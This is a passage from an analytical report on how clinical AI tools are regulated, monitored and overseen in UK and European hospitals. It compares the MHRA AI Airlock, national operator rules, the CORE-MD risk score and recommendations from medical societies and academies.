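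Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, made a similar point when the report came out, saying "the real test" is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. This seems right, because most of the recommendations with dates concern the MHRA, which can change its guidance fairly easily, while the work they imply would fall largely on hospitals.

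Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, supported the Commission's emphasis on continuous monitoring and said that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the mammography and sepsis studies support his claim about performance.

### AI Airlock

AI Airlock, which began in 2024, is a regulatory sandbox in which companies and the MHRA use real products to work through unsolved regulatory problems. The pilot found that products need monitoring after sale to detect changes in performance "or over-reliance by users", according to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*. Regulators' programmes rarely name overreliance as something to monitor in daily use, and hospitals would need a method for monitoring it. They could start by recording how often staff override an output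 and whether the override was right.

The second phase drew 51 applicants. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the products tested included note-taking software, cancer diagnostics and a tool for detecting rare eye diseases. The phase examined how to assess AI-powered laboratory tests and how to keep a product within its intended purpose as its functions grow. It also covered predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes its future updates and how it will test them, and the regulator agrees to them in advance.

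These plans would let manufacturers fix a weak model sooner, which would benefit patients. They could also make updates more frequent, and a hospital may have to reset its alert threshold after each one. The MHRA's coming guidance on device changes should therefore specify what notice hospitals will get, as well as what manufacturers must prove.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately show how a product performs in real use, and that manufacturers should design their monitoring from the outset. The third phase will look at how to do this. The Airlock is a sandbox that works with a small number of products in order to improve the rules, so a hospital can't treat a product's participation as evidence that the product is safe on its own wards.

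### AI note-taking tools

Ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, may be the fastest-spreading AI in the NHS. Medical device law mostly doesn't cover it. Robinson reports that one supplier, Heidi, will soon provide it to 1,239 GP practices in the English Midlands and to more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 trusts.

According to HTN's summary of recent MHRA guidance, these tools are not regulated as medical devices if the manufacturer intends them only to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This is more lenient than NHS England's April 2025 guidance, which said that software using generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably qualify as a device. The difference could reasonably confuse a manufacturer or hospital that followed the earlier advice.

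The MHRA's reading makes sense in terms of intended purpose, since a summary is not a diagnosis, but an error in a summary can still harm a patient. Suppose a patient says that penicillin once gave her a severe rash, but the draft note records no allergies. The doctor reads the draft at the end of a long clinic, finds it fluent and mostly accurate, and signs it. The next doctor then prescribes penicillin. The main safeguard is the clinician's review, and automation bias weakens this kind of check.

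The MHRA advises users of unregulated tools to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. DCB0129 and DCB0160 also apply, so the allergy error belongs in the hospital's hazard log. One possible control is to make the doctor confirm allergies and medicines separately before she can sign the note. HSSIB has opened an investigation into the use of these tools in hospitals and says their safety implications are not fully understood.

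### Germany, France and the Netherlands

Germany sets rules for users of medical devices in an ordinance, the *Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung*. It requires training and instruction, and obliges health facilities with more than 20 employees to appoint a medical device safety officer. The officer is the contact for authorities and manufacturers and coordinates incident reports and corrective measures internally, so a doctor who suspects that an AI tool is failing can report it to the officer. The authorities of the German states supervise compliance.

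The ordinance also requires users to check that a device works properly before they use it. This rule suits hardware such as an infusion pump, because a nurse can check that the pump starts and its alarm sounds. But a nurse can't tell from a sepsis score on a screen whether the model detects 60% of cases or 40%.

In 2021, a French bioethics law added an article specifically on medical AI to the public health code. Article L. 4001-3 applies to devices that use machine learning for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Professionals who use such a device must make sure that the patient has been told about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. The designers must make sure that users can understand how the device works. In France, a woman whose mammogram is analysed with AI therefore has a right to be told, which the AI Act doesn't clearly give her, but telling her does little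 to help the radiologist notice an error.

France relies more on advice for daily practice. The national health authority, HAS, issued a short guide to generative AI in October 2025. It advises professionals to learn how a tool works, verify what it produces, assess whether it still meets their needs, and discuss its use with patients and colleagues. The guide is not binding, but it covers chatbots, which mostly fall outside the rules on medical devices.

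In the Netherlands, hospital associations have agreed a covenant on the safe use of medical technology, from purchase to disposal. Under the covenant, a hospital should analyse the risks of a new technology and make sure that its users are competent before introducing it. The Dutch health inspectorate uses the covenant as a standard when it inspects hospitals, although it isn't a statute. The health ministry also commissioned a guideline for AI prediction models that covers the stages from data collection to daily use, including validation and an assessment of the model's effect on care.

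### The WHO survey

These countries are probably not typical. In the 2025 survey by WHO's European office, only four of the 50 countries that responded had liability standards for AI in health, so at least 28 of the 32 that used AI in diagnosis did so without them. No more than about a quarter reported offering AI training to health workers, whether as students or on the job. The most common barrier to adoption was legal uncertainty, which 86% of countries named.

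Governments described their own systems in the survey, and some may have counted a single university course as training. But a country without liability standards for AI still has ordinary negligence law, so patients there have some remedy. The training figure is more worrying, because ordinary law provides no substitute for training.

### What the European Commission funds

The European Commission has mostly provided funding and advice at this stage. Its COMPASS-AI initiative brings together experts in clinical AI to develop practical guidance on safe deployment, with an early focus on cancer care and care in remote areas. Remote areas are a sensible choice because small hospitals there may lack both a second reader and enough patients to test a device properly.

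TEF-Health, a Commission co-funded programme of about €60 million, lets companies test AI and robotics under realistic conditions in hospitals and laboratories. In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, the Commission also plans a network of screening centres that use AI. If those centres follow fixed protocols and publish their results, they could show whether the good outcomes in Swedish and German breast screening carry over to other countries and diseases.

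None of this is binding on hospitals. COMPASS-AI can recommend a silent run before launch but can't require one. The hospitals that volunteer for such projects are also likely to be those that already take deployment seriously.

### Who has to comply, and who checks

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks before first use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Manufacturers that supply the NHS in England | Hazard log and safety case | Mainly the buyer |
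| DCB0160 | NHS organisations in England | Their own hazard log and safety case | Mainly their own clinical safety officer |
| German operators' ordinance | Hospitals and practices | Instruction of staff, and a check that the device works | State authorities |
| French public health code | Clinicians and designers | Information for the patient, and a device that users can understand | Mainly courts and professional bodies, after a complaint |
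| Dutch covenant | Hospitals, through their associations | Risk analysis and competent users | The health inspectorate |
| UK National Commission's recommendations | Nobody yet | Readiness checks and agreed duties, if adopted | To be settled in the roadmap |
| COMPASS-AI | Nobody | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |

DCB0160 requires hospitals to answer the most useful question, which is what could go wrong with a particular product on a particular ward. But the person who answers it usually works for the trust that wants to launch the product, and may be under pressure to sign. Germany and the Netherlands have outside inspectors, but they also check everything from sterilisation to infusion pumps, so they can spend only a small part of their time on AI.

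England could add an outside check without writing a new standard. An inspector could pick one AI tool per visit, read its hazard log and ask for proof that the controls exist. For the sepsis alert, the proof would be last month's alert rate and the device lead's notes on the patients who developed sepsis without an alert. A hospital that does the monthly review could produce both in a few minutes.

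## What medical societies and academies recommend

The European Society of Radiology wants manufacturers to enable their software to record alert rates and missed cases, which would make it much easier for a hospital to give those figures to an inspector. Other medical bodies have focused on how much evidence a device needs before sale, what a department should check before using one, and who should be responsible for mistakes. None of this advice is binding, though a court could use it to decide what a careful hospital would have done.

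### Monitoring in radiology

The radiology society used a modified Delphi procedure to reach its recommendations, in which experts vote on draft statements and vote again on revised versions of those that fail. Two contributors with knowledge of imaging and regulation drafted 13 statements. The society invited 16 members of its eHealth subcommittee and AI working group to rate them, and 14 completed both rounds. A statement passed if 75% agreed or strongly agreed, or at least 11 of the 14. Eight passed in the first round and four more after revision. Cuocolo and colleagues published the 12 statements in December 2025. The society didn't consult manufacturers or hospital managers as groups, although they would have to do most of the work of implementing the recommendations.

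One of the 12 simply records that imaging staff don't know the rules well enough. Most of the others concern the manufacturer, which should give every department a platform that shows how the device is performing. The platform should be ready the day the device goes live, and the manufacturer should update it whenever it adds a function to the device. The manufacturer should also review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results to users. Any department should be able to ask for pooled figures from all the sites that use the device, as far as data protection law allows. Staff should be able to record problems on the same platform, where their colleagues can see them.

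The hospital's main task would be to collect data through a semi-automated system run by dedicated staff. Some manufacturers now rely on doctors to report voluntarily. The hospital may also need to produce and keep data it would not otherwise have. For example, if AI reconstructs a scanner's images, somebody has to reconstruct a few without it for comparison. When a device has a serious problem, the department should consider telling the referring doctor or the patient.

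The last two statements call for common technical standards so that one screen can cover products from several companies. This matters because few people will keep logging in to a dozen separate websites.

In a department that followed all these recommendations, the device lead might open that screen on Monday morning and see that the chest X-ray tool flagged 70 of last week's 500 images, compared with the usual 50. A rise that large would happen by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. A colleague has noted that the manufacturer updated the software on Thursday, so she warns the radiologists on duty and writes to the company. Without such a system, the radiologists might find the tool more annoying but not realize that it was flagging an unusual number of images.

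She would find it harder to spot missed disease. If 20 patients had cancer and the tool flagged 16 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, against a stated 90%. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If ten hospitals with the same result pooled their figures, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%, and the manufacturer would have to explain the decline. The right to see pooled figures may therefore be the most valuable of the 12 recommendations, particularly for small departments.

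### A score for evidence before sale

CORE-MD, an EU-funded project led by the European Society of Cardiology with a federation of orthopaedic societies, dealt with the evidence needed before a device is in use. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, point out that the MDR requires "sufficient" clinical evidence but does not make clear how much that is. Notified bodies can't tell manufacturers in advance which study designs they are likely to accept, because EU rules forbid them to act as consultants.

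The project reviewed 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices used in cardiology, orthopaedics and diabetes care. Only 19% of the cardiovascular studies, 9% of the orthopaedic studies and 29% of the diabetes studies were randomised trials. The shortage of trials extends beyond AI.

Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025) propose a points system for AI devices in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*. The system uses the same three kinds of evidence as the EU guidance on clinical evaluation, and splits clinical performance into two parts.

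| Component | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical association: can a person understand and check the output? | Easily | With difficulty | Not at all |
| Technical performance: how varied were the test data? | Many different hospitals, machines and patients | Partly different from the training data | Same setting as the training data |
| Clinical performance: how serious is the condition? | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
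| Clinical performance: what is the output for? | To inform | To drive care | To diagnose or treat |

The total score ranges from 4 to 12, and a higher score means more risk. Software that outlines an organ on a scan can get 1 point for clinical association even if nobody can explain how it works, because a doctor can see whether the outline fits the organ.

The points are added in stages. If the two clinical performance scores come to 5 or more, the device should have an extensive clinical evaluation before sale. If they don't, the assessor adds the technical score, and a sum of 6 or more has the same consequence. If the sum is lower, the assessor adds the clinical association score. *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2023), which sets out an earlier version of the system, puts the cut-off for the total at 8. Hardian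 Health's *CORE–MD*, a commentary from a consultancy that advises manufacturers, puts it at 10. That can hardly be right, because a device that reaches the last stage has at most 5 points and can't end up with more than 8, so a cut-off of 10 would never change the result.

Devices below the cut-offs could receive a conditional certificate after a smaller pilot study, and the manufacturer would collect the remaining evidence once the devices were in use.

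The sepsis alert on the hypothetical surgical ward shows how much the wording of the intended purpose matters. In this example, the manufacturer has tested the alert in many different hospitals, and a nurse would find it hard to check a score.

| | The alert drives care | The alert only informs |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of sepsis | 3 | 3 |
| Purpose of the output | 2 | 1 |
| Clinical performance | 5 | 4 |
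| With technical performance added | 6 | 5 |
| With clinical association added | 8 | 7 |
| Evaluation before sale | Extensive | Less extensive |

An alert that sends a nurse to examine a patient seems to drive care. But the manufacturer could argue that it only informs care, since the nurse decides what to do, and so avoid the extensive evaluation. Rademakers and colleagues recommend scoring the most critical use a device might have in practice, which favours the stricter reading, but a notified body would have to insist on it. Hardian Health has a similar worry about other parts of the score, such as whether oversight is "easy" or "difficult". CORE-MD (2024) planned software to calculate the score automatically, but two assessors who entered different answers would still get different results.

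Manufacturers get no credit for promising that a clinician will check the output. Rademakers and colleagues explain that such a check depends too much on the user's expertise, which is unknown at this stage. They add that nobody yet has a rigorous way to make explanations help users recognise bad advice, or to prevent automation bias. Withholding credit is a welcome change from the habit of treating "a doctor makes the final decision" as a safety measure. It fits the Dratsch experiment, where wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

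The treatment of lower-risk devices is less convincing. The 2023 version let their manufacturers leave usability tests and the assessment of training needs until after release, even though usability tests are relatively cheap and the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error before sale. The score also doesn't cover large language models.

CORE-MD has no official status, so notified bodies can ignore its score. A working group of the Medical Device Coordination Group was due to discuss it as a possible contribution to EU guidance.

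### Checks before a department starts

A device could have a good score and still be wrong for a particular hospital. The UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine, a professional body for the specialty, therefore addresses the departments themselves. FICM (2025) recommends that any intensive care department considering an AI model should first:

- appraise the evidence for it
- confirm that it has the necessary clearance and that the planned use matches its intended purpose
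- make sure there is enough local expertise to audit it in use and detect failures
- consider whether something other than AI would solve the problem better.

The third item on the list is demanding, because it implies that a unit with nobody able to audit the model shouldn't start using it. Small hospitals would need outside help. According to UNRIC, WHO's European office wants governments to set up centres of excellence that test technologies and share good practice, and these could provide that help.

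The last item could save a hospital a lot of money, for example where a faster laboratory would help patients with sepsis more than an alert would.

FICM also recommends that intensive care staff use large language models for medical purposes only as part of a cleared device or in ethically approved research. This is stricter than the French health authority's guide for professionals on using generative AI responsibly. FICM's simple rule is easier to remember than a list of precautions, but it will be hard to enforce because so many health professionals have already tried ChatGPT.

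### Training, skills and blame

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) opposes moving medical devices out of the AI Act's main rules. It set out its wider position in *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), which calls for AI training in medical degrees, specialist training and continuing education, with regular courses for practising doctors during working hours. The timing matters because evening courses will mostly attract doctors who are already interested.

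CPME argues that doctors who understand AI's strengths and limits will trust their own judgement more easily and feel less pressure to follow its advice. That is plausible, but the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did much worse when the advice was flawed.

The policy does little more about automation bias than call for strategies to avoid it. On deskilling, CPME asks for measures to preserve critical thinking and for a large, long-term study of how AI affects doctors' skills, training and decisions. The study would also examine what happens when records influenced by AI are used to train later models. Such a study could help settle the disagreement between the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy results. For now, the policy gives heads of department no guidance on how many sessions without AI their staff need.

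CPME is more specific about what doctors need from manufacturers. It says the instructions should include error rates and explain which parts of the system a human can oversee and how. Doctors should also be able to question an output, and CPME favours models that are explainable by design. It says doctors should be able to use a system "with confidence" if the quality of its explanations has been validated. However, in the randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm done by a biased AI.

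CPME's most distinctive demands concern blame. It says doctors should be free to disagree with an AI system, or not use it at all, without suffering for it. The healthcare organisation that adopts the system, possibly together with the developer, should be responsible for errors that arise from its use. CPME also supports compulsory insurance for high-risk AI.

A body that represents doctors has an obvious interest in this arrangement, but there is also a good safety argument for it. The LungIMPACT radiographers followed flags they doubted, and staff like them might use their own judgement more often if hospitals clearly accepted responsibility.

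CPME wants doctors to remain responsible for the final decision and the organisation to answer for errors that come from using AI. These positions are difficult to combine because when a doctor accepts a wrong output, the final decision and the AI error are the same event. National guidelines would have to define when accepting an output was reasonable, and CPME does ask for clinical guidelines that define the standard of care.

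### What the academies ask of governments

In September 2026, the European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC) and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM) published a joint report for policymakers, which they had begun in 2024 with a group of 22 scientists. EASAC's *“AI in European Healthcare” Report Launched* lists ten recommendations, based on the idea that AI deserves no special exemption in healthcare. As with a new drug, someone has to show that AI helps patients, work out what could go wrong and keep checking how well it performs.

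The first recommendation, which is the strongest, would require transparent evaluation of an AI system's net benefit before and after deployment, covering patients' outcomes, safety, quality of life, fairness and cost-effectiveness. Most of the CE-marked radiology products surveyed in 2023 would not meet that standard on published evidence alone.

The academies also recommend EU-wide guidelines on deployment, funding for training, and independent monitoring and auditing. They want patients to be told when AI systems are used and to have accessible means of redress. They also want companies to test products before wider use in regulatory sandboxes similar to the MHRA's AI Airlock.

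Luis Martí-Bonmatí, the radiologist who co-chaired the group, said in Europa Press' *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026) that everyone agreed high-risk AI in healthcare needs strict human oversight. The hardest part was turning such principles into recommendations that made sense for 29 national health systems with different budgets and levels of digitalisation. The balance between regulation and innovation was perhaps the most controversial point, because very rigid rules can delay tools with clinical value. The members also debated how far to impose common data standards on countries that run their own health systems.

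This may explain why the ten recommendations are so general. "Train staff" is reasonable advice in all 29 systems, but it gives a health minister little idea of what to fund first.

The agreement between these bodies is also not fully independent. Martí-Bonmatí co-wrote the radiology society's consensus, and Christian Lovis, who leads CPME's work on AI, was a member of the academies' group. Their expertise makes them worth listening to, but their organisations' support for the same idea shouldn't count as several separate judgements.

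### Where the recommendations differ

| Body | Who would do most of the new work | Training | When the evidence should come |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Society of Radiology | Manufacturers, with data from hospitals | None of the 12 statements requires it | Continuously after launch |
| CORE-MD | Manufacturers | Manufacturers should assess what users need | Mostly before sale for higher-risk devices, more of it afterwards for others |
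| CPME | Hospitals and national authorities | In medical education and during working hours | Certification first, then continuous monitoring |
| EASAC and FEAM | The EU and national governments | Public funding | Before and after deployment |
| FICM | Intensive care departments | Encouraged | Before local use, followed by audits |

None of these recommendations would stop an untrained clinician from using a device. CPME comes closest to compulsory training, since every future doctor would have to take a subject included in the medical degree, but this would not train doctors who have already qualified. A strict training requirement would have a practical drawback, because a hospital that couldn't train its night staff in time would have to switch the device off at night. Because the evidence for general AI courses is weak, a sensible compromise might be to require only a short session on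 the particular device and its known errors.

The dispute over when evidence should be required is more serious. CORE-MD would accept less evidence before a low-risk device is sold in return for more afterwards. In its Delphi vote, 88% of the experts supported this for low-risk devices with a clear benefit. The usual argument is that heavy evidence requirements can keep useful software off the market.

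But accepting less evidence at the start works only if the rest arrives later. Cuocolo and colleagues conclude that surveillance of AI devices is well established in principle but not carried out in practice, because standards and requirements are unclear. If regulators adopted the CORE-MD score today, they could therefore never receive the later evidence. They would need to set a deadline for the manufacturer to produce it and suspend the certificate if the manufacturer doesn't. The member states' plan to end routine five-yearly recertification for most devices would remove one natural deadline.

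### The evidence behind the advice

Most of these recommendations rest on expert opinion. The radiology consensus has six references, none of which is a trial of a monitoring platform. CORE-MD consulted more people (33 clinical experts in the first Delphi session and 26 in the second), but 80% support for a scoring system shows only that the experts favored it. Rademakers and colleagues acknowledge that the score still needs scientific evaluation. Several notified bodies could test it by scoring the same 20 devices and comparing the results.

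The problems that the recommendations address are much better documented than the benefits of following them. The different results on Philips mammography machines and the failures of the original Epic sepsis model both support FICM's advice to audit a model locally. Neither shows that a local audit would catch such a problem in time, or that a department with a dashboard harms fewer patients. It would be unreasonable to demand a randomised trial before a hospital counts its alerts, because counting takes little work and is unlikely to hurt anyone. A monitoring system that takes a lot of staff time deserves closer scrutiny, because the same staff could be treating patients.

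Most large departments could probably follow the advice to review each device's alert rate and user comments. If this takes two hours a month per device, ten devices take 20 hours, or about half a working week. Finding out what happened to the patients takes far longer. At five minutes per record, checking 1,000 patients takes 83 hours, and if 1% of them have the disease, the department learns about only ten relevant cases.

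A department would therefore need automatic links between the AI output and later pathology reports or cancer registries. Without them, a hospital can collect plenty of data on the device's output but very little on whether it was correct.

CPME says that individual doctors have no spare time to look for good AI systems, and that nobody currently has the duty to do so or the authority to act on what they learn. It also mentions servers, specialist staff and equipment that can become obsolete within three to five years. A hospital that has spent its AI budget on licences may struggle to pay for a device lead.

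### Who does the manufacturer's work?

A radiologist could fairly object that this monitoring is the manufacturer's job, because the MDR makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance and the company earns money from the device. If she records the device's errors, reports its failures and looks up the cancers it missed, she is doing unpaid work for the company. She may also be blamed if she doesn't notice a problem.

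Cuocolo and colleagues state that legal responsibility for surveillance stays with the provider, and they want institutions to collect the data so that surveillance does not depend on a doctor's goodwill. Rademakers and colleagues warn against using human oversight to shift accountability for the output from the manufacturer solely to the person supervising it. They would consider holding both the manufacturer and the organisation using the device liable. CPME says health professionals must not become the "scapegoat" when an AI system malfunctions.

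This answer works well for legal responsibility but less well for the work itself. Some of that work can't be left to the manufacturer, because the later diagnoses are in the hospital's records, which the company usually can't access. The radiology society's solution protects the individual doctor by giving the task to her hospital, which would use its own IT systems and staff. The hospital would then pay to collect much of the data that helps the manufacturer understand its product better.

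Monitoring also creates a record of what the hospital knew. If a dashboard shows for three months that a device is flagging half as many patients as before, and nobody acts, a patient's lawyer will ask why. Some hospitals might decide it is safer not to monitor. The AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk devices would make that decision harder to justify, if the duty survives the MDR reform.

Hospitals could address part of the problem in the purchase contract. It could require the manufacturer to provide the platform and the six-monthly review, and either to pay for the staff hours spent collecting outcomes or to reduce the licence fee accordingly. A single small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but a regional network that buys for a dozen hospitals would have a much better chance.
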